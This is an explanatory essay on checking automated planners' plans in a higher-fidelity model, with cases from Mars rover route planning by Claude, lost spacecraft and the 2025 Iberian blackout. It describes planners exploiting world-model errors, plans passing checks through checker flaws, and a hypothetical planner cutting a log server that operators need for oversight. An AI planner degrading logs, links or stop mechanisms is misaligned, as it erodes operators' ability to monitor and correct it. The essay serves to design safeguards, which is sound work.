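# Checking an AI planner's outputs against a higher-fidelity world model before execution

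## What it means to check a plan in a second, richer model

Checking a plan in a second model is a safeguard for automated systems that choose their actions by search. One program looks for a sequence of actions that scores well in a simplified model of the world. Before anyone carries out the plan, a second program simulates it, or proves something about it, in a more detailed model, and the plan goes ahead only if the predicted outcome is acceptable. Spacecraft operators, electricity grid operators and network engineers use versions of this procedure, and some AI researchers want to apply it to much more general systems. It is usually used to catch plans that would fail or do damage. A harder question is whether it would also catch a plan that leaves people less able to see what a system is doing, correct it or stop it, when the planner's model leaves all of this out.

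### Terms

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that scores well in some model of the world. A world model describes states and how actions change them. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, writes the classical form as ŝₜ₊₁ = WM(sₜ, aₜ), where the model takes the state and action at step t and returns a predicted next state. Feeding each prediction back in with the next action gives a forecast for the whole plan. It helps to consult a model first because real actions are expensive, slow, and often irreversible. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* adds that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none.

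The planner optimises its plan against the planning model. The finished plan then runs in a second, richer model, the checking model, before execution. A checking model can be richer because it is more accurate about the same quantities or because it contains more quantities. Fidelity, meaning how closely a model's predictions match the real system, therefore only makes sense for a stated set of quantities. For example, a simulation of a data centre could predict every temperature to a tenth of a degree but contain no access rights. Independence is the degree to which the checking model's errors are unrelated to the planning model's errors. It is harder to achieve than it seems, because separately written programs can share mistakes.

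A digital twin is a simulation of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system. The definition in the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also requires that the twin's predictions inform decisions about the real system. A twin can show what a plan would do to a particular building tonight, while a generic simulator can show what it would do to a typical building.

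A safety specification states precisely, in the checking model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires a world model that is detailed enough to express the specification and covers every future effect relevant to it. The paper leaves the judging to a verifier, a component that supplies a proof or a bound on probability. Simpler systems use a simulator and a list of limits instead.

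Oversight variables are the parts of a model that represent people's means of monitoring, correcting or stopping the system, such as sensors, logs, radio links, access rights and stop commands. An oversight effect is any change that a plan causes in those variables, intended or not.

### From proposal to execution

The planner proposes a plan, and the checking model predicts what the plan will do. The system then compares this prediction with the specification and accepts, rejects or repairs the plan before executing anything.

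Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, built such a loop for a small robot arm that moves coloured blocks. A vision-language model proposes three candidate plans from a camera image and an instruction. A learned world model predicts the result of each step, and a separate critic network scores whether the predicted states follow from one another and end with the goal met. The arm carries out a plan that scores high enough. If none does, the vision-language model proposes new plans, at most twice. Over 60 episodes the arm completed 83.3% of its tasks, against 53.3% when it carried out the first proposal. Filtering out bad plans can explain only a little of that gap. The unchecked proposals were correct in 93.3% of episodes, so faulty plans account for 4 of the 28 failures without checking, and the rest came from errors in grasping and placing.

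The system's designers choose what happens to a plan that never passes the check, and in this system the arm executes it anyway. When Eze and Crick substituted a weaker world model, 38% of plans ran out of attempts and were executed without approval. These plans succeeded slightly more often (67%) than the approved ones (59%), so with the weaker model, the critic's verdict was almost useless for predicting success.

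Repair works better when the check locates the fault. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society of AI agents, the simulator returns the first step at which a plan breaks a constraint, so the repair can start there. Checking can also continue during execution. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent for unfamiliar puzzle games whose plan executor compares the predicted screen with the real one after each step and halts at the first mismatch. However, the agent also has direct access to the game and can bypass the executor, so the check constrains only the actions that go through it.

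### Why the best plan in a simple model disappoints

A planner returns the plan with the best predicted score, and in a large set of plans, that prediction tends to have an error in the plan's favor. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose each option i has a true value μᵢ and an estimate Vᵢ whose average is μᵢ, and the decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, so its average is at least as high as the best true value. No option is worth more than that, so the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value on average whenever errors can change which option ranks first.

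The size of the effect depends on how close the options' true values are. With three options of equal true value, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the average disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move apart. In a correction to the 2006 article, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally printed, when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they lie two apart. Disappointment also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that draws on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, gives about two standard deviations for 30 options, and planners compare far more than that.

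Random noise alone is enough to produce the curse, but a world model is usually also wrong in particular places, and a search can find plans that exploit those errors. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a planner that had to get a ball into a cup and tried to pass it through the bottom, because the learned model allowed it. Replacing the single model with an ensemble of several was not enough to prevent such exploitation.

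Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how the problem develops during a search. Their planners used latent world models, which predict the future in the compressed features of an image encoder. The main search procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in a simulator that served as ground truth. On a task called Wall, where an agent must go through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds. It then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept going down. At least one round's plan solved 122 of the problems, but the final plan failed on 64 of those.

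Tian and colleagues could barely separate failing plans from working ones using the planning model's predictions. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best of the other measures they computed from the predictions reached 0.56 on Wall. This is the strongest argument for checking plans against something other than the planning model's own predictions.

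Not every search ends this way. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, and six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved. The failures on Wall came from position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner it tested overestimated how well its plans would do in the environment, all by nearly the same amount. It found no evidence that its planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did. Part of the overestimate came from how the value estimates were fitted rather than from the search.

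*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares how two models rank policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and counts the models as exploitable if one ranks policy A above policy B and the other ranks B above A. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that any two models that do not agree on the whole ranking contain such a reversal, provided that each model distinguishes between some policies and the set of policies is rich enough. Accurate prediction limits the size of reversals but does not remove them. If δ is the largest gap between the two models' next-state probabilities and the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur while the planning horizon is below √(ε/δ). With δ at 0.001, this bound allows reversals of up to about 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 over 10 steps, and up to about 10 out of 100 over 100 steps,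 which is ten times as large relative to the total.

The theorem also applies to the checking model, which is imperfect too. If a rejected plan goes back for repair until some version passes, the loop is searching for a plan that the checking model accepts, and that version may pass because of an error in the model.

### Effects on things outside the model

The errors discussed so far were wrong predictions about quantities in the planning model. A plan can also affect things the model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and splashes pedestrians. Driving through the puddles at speed is the best way to minimise travel time, and the car's model does not include the effect on pedestrians.

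A planner gives identical scores to two plans that differ only in something its model leaves out. It will therefore choose a plan for the slightest advantage in a modeled quantity, however much harm that plan does outside the model. This can happen without bad intent or a mistaken prediction, and more accurate travel-time estimates would not prevent it. Moving to a simulator does not solve the problem by itself because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, people build simulators too and leave things out of them.

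### Ten servers

A data centre has ten servers, each able to carry 100 units of customer load, and tonight's demand is 620 units. A planner has to cut electricity use, and its model includes only each machine's load and wattage. Six servers could carry only 600 units, so seven must stay on, leaving 80 units of spare capacity. The planner moves the load off the three machines that are easiest to do without in its model and switches them off. One of the three hosts the log collector, which gathers records of what all the other machines do. Operators rely on it to notice and trace faults.

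Picking three of the ten servers at random would include the log server 30% of the time, in 36 of the 120 possible combinations. But the planner's choice may not be random. The log server answers no customer requests, so it can look nearly idle in a model that counts only customer load, and nearly idle machines are cut first. Equipment that people use to oversee a system often adds nothing to the planner's score, so the planner can make savings by cutting it without lowering the score.

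The plan has no flaw in the planning model, where seven machines meet the demand and the other three use no power. The model doesn't include logging, so nothing in it changes when logging stops.

When the same plan is run in a checking model that also contains service dependencies (which program runs on which machine, and which people and programs rely on it), the simulation again shows 620 units of demand on 700 units of capacity, with every customer service running. It also shows the log collector down. Although the output includes this effect on oversight, the check can still pass the plan. If the specification requires only that demand is met and that customer services stay up, the log collector's outage has no influence on the verdict.

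The checker in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), designed for robots and other embodied agents, applies each action to a temporary copy of the world state, infers what follows, and checks whether anything now belongs to a class that its designers have marked as unsafe. A consequence outside those classes does not stop the plan, even if the checker has inferred it correctly.

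The server plan passes at first but fails once the model also requires the log collector to be running and reachable. One fix is to keep the log server on and switch off the next-best candidate instead, which uses a few more watts. Another is to move the collector before switching the server off, which takes a few minutes.

On June 2, 2019, maintenance at one Google location led automation software to stop network control jobs in several. *Google cloud Fails during maintenance*, a summary of the incident, attributes this to two misconfigurations and a software bug acting together, and says those jobs should never have been eligible for stopping. According to Google Cloud's own report, the resulting congestion disrupted the engineers' tools, so they struggled at first to establish what the outage had affected. No optimiser chose that shutdown, but as in the server example, the automation removed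 part of what people needed to understand and repair its effects.

### Four conditions for detecting an oversight effect

Removing one part of the successful server check at a time shows what the check depended on. This gives four conditions, which come from a constructed example and are an aid to analysis, not an established theorem.

1. The checking model contains the oversight variable. Without an entry for the log collector, no simulation can show it going down, however exact the rest may be.
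2. The checking model gets the causal path from the plan to that variable right. Suppose that the dependency map is a month old and places the collector on a machine that stays on. The simulation then shows logging intact. Fresh data from a digital twin would help, but if both models draw on the same stale inventory, the second repeats the first one's error.
3. The specification protects the variable. Otherwise the model predicts the loss and the plan passes.
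4. The simulated period is long enough for the effect to appear. Suppose that the specification forbids any gap in the records, and that each server can store its own log lines for six hours while the collector is down. A simulation of the first hour shows no gap. At Google, too, the network ran normally for a while after its control jobs had stopped.

The second and fourth conditions are in tension, because errors accumulate as a simulation runs longer. In a simple calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one minute and ε is 0.001, this lower bound is 0.94 for a one-hour simulation and 0.70 for the six hours the servers' storage takes to fill.

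Detail also takes computing time, so it matters where designers add it. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) addresses a narrower problem, planners that have to stop and replan in risky situations, and finds that improving a model is more useful in the states that lead to those situations. By analogy, a checking model meant to protect oversight needs detail around events that could stop a log, break a link or block a login.

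The conditions apply to a check that gives its verdict automatically. An operator who looks through the simulated outcome might notice the missing log collector even though no rule mentions it, and a check may also reject a harmful plan for an unrelated reason. Neither is reliable when there are thousands of plans to check.

The third condition requires people to name what they want protected. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it infeasible to anticipate every side effect at design time, and they are surely right about side effects in general. Oversight variables are more tractable because operators can usually list the logs, links and credentials they depend on, and the list is short compared with everything a plan might disturb. The list still has to be correct in the running system. In Google's automation, the setting for which jobs maintenance could stop was wrong.

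## Checking spacecraft commands before they are sent

A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Because of this delay, operators can't steer a rover live or cancel a bad turn after seeing it begin. They write a whole drive in advance, check it on the ground, send it, and find out later how it went. Space agencies have worked this way for decades, and in that time they have sent several commands that ended missions.

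### Two drives that Claude planned

On 8 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater, and two days later it drove another 246 metres. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, planned both routes in a trial run by engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the usual method, which human drivers have followed for 28 years. They study the terrain and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions.

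Claude worked from images taken by HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a satellite orbiting Mars, and from terrain slopes taken from digital elevation models. It used these to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover, and Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language that JPL's rover teams have used since an earlier mission.

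The engineers then ran the drive commands through a digital twin of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 telemetry variables (readings that a spacecraft sends home about its own condition). JPL says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check, in which the simulation also tested the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. A compatibility check can catch commands that the software would reject or mishandle, but predicting hazards also requires a model of the terrain.

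People also reviewed the plans, which Anthropic reports needed only minor changes. It describes one change, made where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split the route more precisely there. JPL states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but the drivers also had these photographs. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* adds that the drivers set the opening stretch of the 10 December drive using the rover's pictures of the surface ahead.

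Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports an error that the twin caught. This doesn't count against the twin, since a check should find nothing wrong with a sound plan, but two sound plans give no evidence of how often it would catch a bad one. The only correction either organization describes, at the ripples, came from drivers who had better pictures than the planner. It doesn't show that human judgment is better than simulation, because engineers could give the same pictures to the planner or build them into the checking model.

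NASA has published a map of the second drive with the AI's route in magenta and the rover's actual track in orange, and describes the two as "very closely matching". The match is only partly due to the plan, because Perseverance also does some of its own navigation. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation of the same drive, shows the rover's software comparing possible paths from moment to moment on a height map built from data it collects as it goes. The software may only choose paths inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. The rover's navigation was therefore another safeguard during the drive, and it used closer and newer data than Claude had.

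### What the twin represents

The twin mainly models the rover. Half a million telemetry variables should cover its behaviour in great detail, but they provide much less information about the ground. JPL's release does not describe how the twin models soil. A route planner can use orbital images and elevation data to avoid steep slopes and boulder fields, but these data are a poor guide to how much weight the surface will bear.

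In 2009 the Spirit rover became embedded in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, as Buntz recounts. A simulation that treated such soil as firm could correctly predict the motors, steering and software until the rover reached it, and be wrong about everything afterward. Modeling the rover in more detail would not help. A twin can reliably predict whether the rover will turn its wheels on command without reliably predicting whether they will move it.

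Some of the twin's variables very probably represent the rover's radio and antenna, because a rover reports on both. But neither JPL nor Anthropic describes a rule that would have rejected a plan because it degraded the operators' ability to communicate with the rover. This mattered little in this trial because the engineers had delegated only the placing of waypoints. A bad route can strand a rover or break it, but it has few ways to interfere with the radio directly. Limiting what a planner may command therefore reduces some risks before any simulation starts.

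When a command rewrites a spacecraft's memory, a mistake in maintaining one system can disable another, because the same computer may hold the settings for the batteries, the solar panels and the antenna. In each of the three losses below, ground controllers lost control of a spacecraft because of commands they had sent. People wrote those commands, with no AI planner involved.

### Three spacecraft lost to their own commands

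Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still sending pictures and weather data in October 1982. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that one of the lander's two radio receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, a dish that works properly only when it points at Earth. A stored program kept the dish pointed, using settings meant to last through 1994. All commands to the lander and replies from it depended on those settings.

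By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing their capacity to hold charge. Several battery experts reviewed the problem that August, and the project decided to charge the batteries less often, discharge them more deeply and recharge them for shorter periods. Controllers sent the new sequence on 19 November and never received the lander's next transmission. They first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, but within a week they found that the new battery settings had overwritten the antenna-pointing settings in memory, so the antenna was moving according to the battery settings.

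The new sequence may have been an excellent plan for the batteries, and more expertise about batteries would not have exposed its flaw. The checks that Mudgway describes could not expose it either. Staff at the ground station loaded the commands by hand, and analysts recalled them and validated the bit pattern. This confirmed that the station would transmit what the team wrote, but it did not test what the commands would do on board. The check did not meet the first condition for detection because it did not model the antenna.

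After the loss, the team used an old simulation program for the lander to work out where the antenna was pointing, given the battery numbers in the lander's memory. Mudgway describes no such run before the loss, and one might have revealed the problem or missed it. AMSAT, an amateur satellite radio organisation, reports in a column that the team's chart of the lander's memory did not reflect software changes made earlier in the mission. This is a secondary account, and Mudgway does not mention an outdated chart. If the account is right, a simulation built from the same chart would have placed the battery settings somewhere harmless and shown the antenna still pointing at Earth. The second condition, a correct causal path from the plan to the oversight variable, would also have failed.

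The Soviet probe Phobos 1 was launched in July 1988 to study the larger of Mars's two moons. On 29 August, controllers uploaded software with one wrong character, and the upload switched off the attitude control system, which keeps a spacecraft facing the right way. The Space Review attributes the damage to both this error and missing safeguards in the flight operating system. NASA's mission summary, *Phobos 1*, also attributes the loss of the probe to a faulty command sequence from Earth.

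In a widely repeated version of the story, the computer that normally checked commands was out of service, and controllers went ahead without it. The evidence for this detail is weaker than the evidence for the faulty command. If it is true, even a very good checking model would have made no difference, and the main failure lies outside the four conditions, which all assume that a check takes place. The missing onboard safeguard is closer to a failure of the third condition, since the software evidently had no rule to stop an upload from switching off attitude control in flight. With such a rule and a check that ran, this should have been the easiest of the three errors to catch, because the harmful effect followed directly from the upload.

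Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, had been operating for ten years when it went silent in November 2006. The review board's report, *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (NASA, 2007), traces the loss to an attempt to correct a small inconsistency in the orbiter's memory. The orbiter had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. One setting specified where to point the main antenna in contingency mode, a protective state entered after a fault. In September 2005, operators updated this setting on the two systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The mismatch was too small to matter, but it showed up in a later memory readout. When operators tried to correct it in June 2006, they wrote to the wrong memory addresses.

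The misplaced data disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode. Neither change had a visible effect for five months. On 2 November, controllers sent a command to move the arrays away from the Sun, and one array hit its mechanical stop. The onboard fault protection wrongly diagnosed the array as stuck and put the orbiter into contingency mode, in an orientation that left one battery in direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not support the full load, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

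Controllers saw a series of alarms at the start of their last contact, but no sign of immediate danger. The main receivers detected no signal at the next scheduled contact, about two hours later. The corrupted setting had turned the antenna away from Earth, so controllers could not learn that a battery was overheating while the spacecraft still had some power.

A check in June would have had to meet the fourth condition, a simulated period long enough for the effect to appear. A simulation of the following week would have shown a healthy spacecraft. A five-month simulation would also have needed to include an event that put the spacecraft into contingency mode, because the corrupted antenna direction mattered only in that mode. Five months contain about 216,000 one-minute steps. Under the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee of 0.9 over that period would require a chance of error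 below roughly one in two million at each step.

The team had a second opportunity on 2 November, when the arrays were about to move. A short simulation would have been enough then, provided it used the settings actually in the orbiter's memory. A digital twin loaded with a recent memory readout could have shown the array passing its proper limit, but one that still contained the settings the team had meant to send would have approved the command. In November, therefore, the second condition was the one at risk, and the team needed recent data to meet it.

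The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* lists among the board's recommendations a more thorough review of all non-routine changes to stored data before upload. Reviewers can list the memory locations that a command will change, compare them with the locations it is supposed to change, and reject the command if the two lists differ. They do not have to predict consequences such as a battery overheating five months later. The comparison requires an accurate map of the memory, which Viking's controllers may have lacked, but keeping a map accurate is easier than predicting everything that a write to the wrong location could do.

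Both American spacecraft were far beyond their planned lifetimes, with smaller teams than before. By 1982, Viking's controllers were loading commands by hand because the computers that had automated the work were gone. The board that investigated the loss of Mars Global Surveyor found no direct evidence that staff and budget cuts had caused it, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. It also noted that nobody had assessed the risks from normal staff turnover. A model used to check commands also gradually goes out of date unless someone records every change to the spacecraft.

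### Why every plan has to preserve the radio link

Viking's controllers knew what was wrong with the lander within a week, but they tried for over three months to fix it without success. They calculated when the misdirected antenna would sweep past Earth. They transmitted at 80 kilowatts, which they estimated made the signal 10 to 25 times stronger than the lander needed, even when it arrived outside the antenna's main beam. When the repair sequences grew too long to enter by hand, engineers wrote software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes, and in one session in February 1983 they sent 312. None of these attempts produced a reply. Mudgway dates the end of the mission to March, although JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) describes plans to listen once more in May.

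Most faults on a spacecraft leave controllers time to correct them. If a charging schedule turns out badly, they can send another one the following week. If they lose the radio link, they cannot correct that fault or any later one, and they may not even learn which faults have occurred. No one can visit a lander on Mars to restore the link. Flight rules, the constraints that every command sequence on a mission must satisfy, therefore give the link special treatment. A sequence meant to improve the batteries must leave the link working, even if its designers never thought about radio.

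Rules of this kind can also protect the ability to stop a spacecraft. A NASA directive in force during the Viking mission required that ground controllers be able to turn a spacecraft on and off, partly because of concern about radio transmissions that nobody could control. In August 1980, for example, controllers switched off the Viking 1 orbiter's transmitters before they lost control of it, to satisfy international agreements.

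The lander's team obtained a waiver from this directive in January 1982. They wanted to install a program that would make the lander transmit on its own if about eight weeks passed without a command, in case its last receiver failed. NASA accepted the argument that the transmitter would stay on its approved channel and was programmed to shut down in 1996. The lander should have started transmitting on its own in early 1983, but ground stations received no signal. The backup was designed for a failed receiver and relied on the same antenna and pointing settings as ordinary contact, so overwriting those settings probably disabled both.

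A rule about the link can be short. It might require that, after any sequence, the antenna reaches Earth at the next scheduled contact and the spacecraft accepts a command. The same rule applies to a battery update and a software upload, because writing it doesn't require guessing how a plan might break the link. But the rule only satisfies the third condition. The checking model still has to contain everything the link depends on, including systems other than the radio. JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* explains that the orbiter used attitude-control gas to keep its antenna pointed at Earth and its solar panels at the Sun. Running out of gas therefore threatened both communication and power.

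A rule against weakening the radio link with Earth also needs exceptions. While engineers were still searching for Mars Global Surveyor, Spaceflight Now reported that the spacecraft was programmed to respond to a stuck solar array by turning the array and the rest of the craft toward the Sun, even if that reduced communication with Earth. This was reasonable in principle, because the radio needs power. The rule must state how much a plan may weaken the link and for how long, and the spacecraft must then be able to restore contact without help from the ground.

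## Checking electricity dispatch against a fuller model of the grid

Electricity grid operators approve a new plan every day, revise it as the day goes on, and routinely check it in a second model. The plan, called a dispatch, sets how much each power station will generate in each period. Supply has to match demand at every moment without overloading any line. A British research programme on AI with safety guarantees has made grid balancing one of its targets.

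### A planning model without voltage

Planners commonly use a "DC" power-flow model to find the cheapest outputs for hundreds of generators. The grid carries alternating current, but the model is called "DC" because its equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit. It assumes that every point on the grid is at its nominal voltage, that lines lose no energy, and that the alternating voltages at the two ends of a line are only slightly out of step. The active power on a line, which is the part that does useful work, then equals the angle between those two voltages divided by the line's reactance X, a measure of how strongly it impedes alternating current. These equations are linear, so an optimiser can search them quickly and prove that its answer is the cheapest one in the model.

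The "AC" model drops those assumptions. It has a variable for the voltage at every point, and it includes reactive power, which moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Reactive power largely determines voltage. Equipment that supplies it raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. The AC equations are nonlinear, so a computer has to solve them by successive approximation, and sometimes they have no solution.

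A grid with two points is enough to show the difference. A power station holds one end of a line at voltage 1 (engineers write voltages as fractions of the nominal value, and scale power in a similar way). The line has no losses and a reactance X of 0.4. A town at the other end draws active power P and reactive power Q. If V is the town's voltage and δ the angle between the two ends, then P = V sin δ / X and Q = (V cos δ − V²) / X. Squaring and adding these equations removes the angle:

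V⁴ + (2QX − 1)V² + X²(P² + Q²) = 0

This is a quadratic equation in V², and the larger solution is the normal operating state. The DC model sets V to 1 and sin δ to δ, which leaves only δ = PX.

| Active power P | Reactive power Q | DC model: angle in radians | AC model: voltage in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | no solution |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.32 | 1.07 |
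| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.11 |

In the first row, the DC model gives an unremarkable angle of about 18 degrees, but the AC model gives a voltage of 0.74, far below a usual lower limit of 0.95. In the second row, the town needs somewhat more power. The DC model still returns an ordinary answer, but the AC equation has no real solution, which means the line can't deliver that much power at any voltage.

In the last two rows, Q is negative, so the town's end of the line has a surplus of reactive power. The voltage there is too high, and it rises further when active power falls from 0.8 to zero. In the DC model, the same change reduces the angle to zero, which makes the line look safer. Spain's grid failure in 2025 also involved excessively high voltage.

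### Returning a violation to the planner

When a dispatch fails the AC check, the operator sends it back with an additional constraint. Suppose a line carries a flow f above its limit F. For each generator g, engineers calculate the sensitivity s_g, which is the change in that flow when the generator produces one more megawatt. If Δp_g is the change in the generator's output, the new constraint is f + Σ s_g Δp_g ≤ F. It is linear, so the planner can add it to its problem and solve again. The sensitivities are approximate and the new plan may overload a different line, so the AC check runs again after each solve until it finds no violation.

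Voltage is harder to handle because the planning model has no voltage variable to constrain. Reducing active power alone may not fix it. In the first row of the table, the town's voltage would still be only 0.86 if it drew no active power and Q stayed at 0.3. If the town's active and reactive demand fell in proportion, the voltage would reach 0.95 once P was down to 0.27. The check could therefore return the constraint P ≤ 0.27, but this would cut off two thirds of the town's supply.

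A better solution is to require a generator in the town to run. If it supplied 0.32 units of reactive power, the voltage would be 0.95 while the line still carried the full 0.8 units of active power. The planner already decides which generators run, so the operator can impose this requirement even though the planning model doesn't include voltage. In that model, the extra generator will look like an unnecessary expense. If somebody tries to save money by removing the requirement, the planner will switch the generator off again.

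Operators also check whether the plan would still work if a component failed. In N-1 analysis, a program removes one component at a time, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, and recalculates the grid without it. The plan passes if the grid stays within limits in every case. Suppose the line to the town is really two parallel lines, each with a reactance of 0.8. The plan with P at 0.27 gives a voltage of 0.95 while both lines are working and 0.87 if one fails. To keep the voltage at 0.95 after a failure, the operator would have to halve the delivery again.

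An ordinary power-flow calculation gives the state in which the grid settles. It doesn't show the seconds before that, when automatic protection may disconnect more equipment. To see those seconds, operators need a dynamic simulation, which requires much more detailed information about how each generator reacts.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

In Spain, an electricity market fills the planner's role. Power stations submit offers, and the market result determines which will run. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, then checks whether those stations are enough to control the voltage and adds others where it considers them necessary, as it explains in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

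In April 2025, only conventional plants (nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric) had to adjust their reactive power in response to voltage. Solar and wind farms kept theirs in a fixed ratio to their active output. When a solar farm halved its production, it also halved the reactive power it absorbed, whatever the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says that almost all comparable systems gave up fixed ratios ten to twenty years ago. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities with an interest in how the blackout is explained, paid for the review.

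The blackout happened at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it in its summary *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. It set up a panel of 49 experts, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026.

The trouble started when power and voltage began to oscillate across the grid, with two large episodes beginning at 12:03 and 12:19. To damp the oscillations, the operator reduced exports and reconnected transmission lines that had been out of service. Both measures worked, but they also raised the voltage, because lines that carry less power consume less reactive power (see the last row of the table). The operator had also disconnected several shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was dipping during the oscillations.

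From 12:32:00 the voltage rose almost in a straight line. The Spanish government's inquiry, published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, found that it went from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds at one substation. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the final report, states that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts during this period and so absorbed less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar units shed another 208 megawatts.

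Then generators began to disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press briefing, lists three main events:

- At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation in Granada.
- At 12:33:16, 727 megawatts of solar generation in Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, 928 megawatts of solar and wind generation in five provinces.

Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators. By 12:33:19 the grids of Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France tripped. The grid's automatic defences disconnected customers, as they were designed to do in a shortage of generation, but Red Eléctrica points out that disconnecting customers raises the voltage.

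### What the Spanish check assumed

Red Eléctrica checked the market's result for voltage, so replacing a DC model with an AC one would not have prevented this blackout. The weak part of its check was the description of how the equipment would behave.

In defence of its decisions, the operator says that its daily calculations assumed every generator would comply with the regulations (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The panel found that several large conventional generators reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time. The rules set no criteria for how fast a generator had to respond and no financial penalty for falling short. In a simulation that Red Eléctrica presented afterward, Spain stays connected to France if the conventional generators follow the voltage rule and loses the connection if they don't.

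The utilities reject this account. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that their industry group, AELEC, said its members had complied and the operator had scheduled too few conventional plants. The panel took no position on liability, and its findings partly support both sides. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and either better compliance or more conventional plants would have provided those reserves.

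When designing a check, the operator's assumption matters more than the dispute over blame. The operator used a rulebook, which describes how equipment ought to behave, to predict how it would behave. The second condition for detection, a correct causal path from the plan to the effect, depends on that prediction. A checking model could instead have used meter readings from earlier weeks, which could have shown how the generators usually responded.

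The grid had also changed since the operator planned the day. According to EPRI, the operator had scheduled two generators to control voltage in the southwest, but one dropped out the night before and the operator did not replace it. The number of large conventional units controlling voltage was then the lowest recorded in 2025. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at a Madrid university, calculate that 22.9% of the 400-kilovolt network by length was switched off at nine that morning, partly to hold the voltage down. By 12:30 the operator had reconnected ten circuits to damp oscillations, and the government inquiry describes the network as more tightly meshed than planned. EPRI found nothing in the investigation reports available at the time about which of those reconnections the day-ahead study had considered, so the study may have checked a network with fewer circuits connected than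 the one operating at 12:30.

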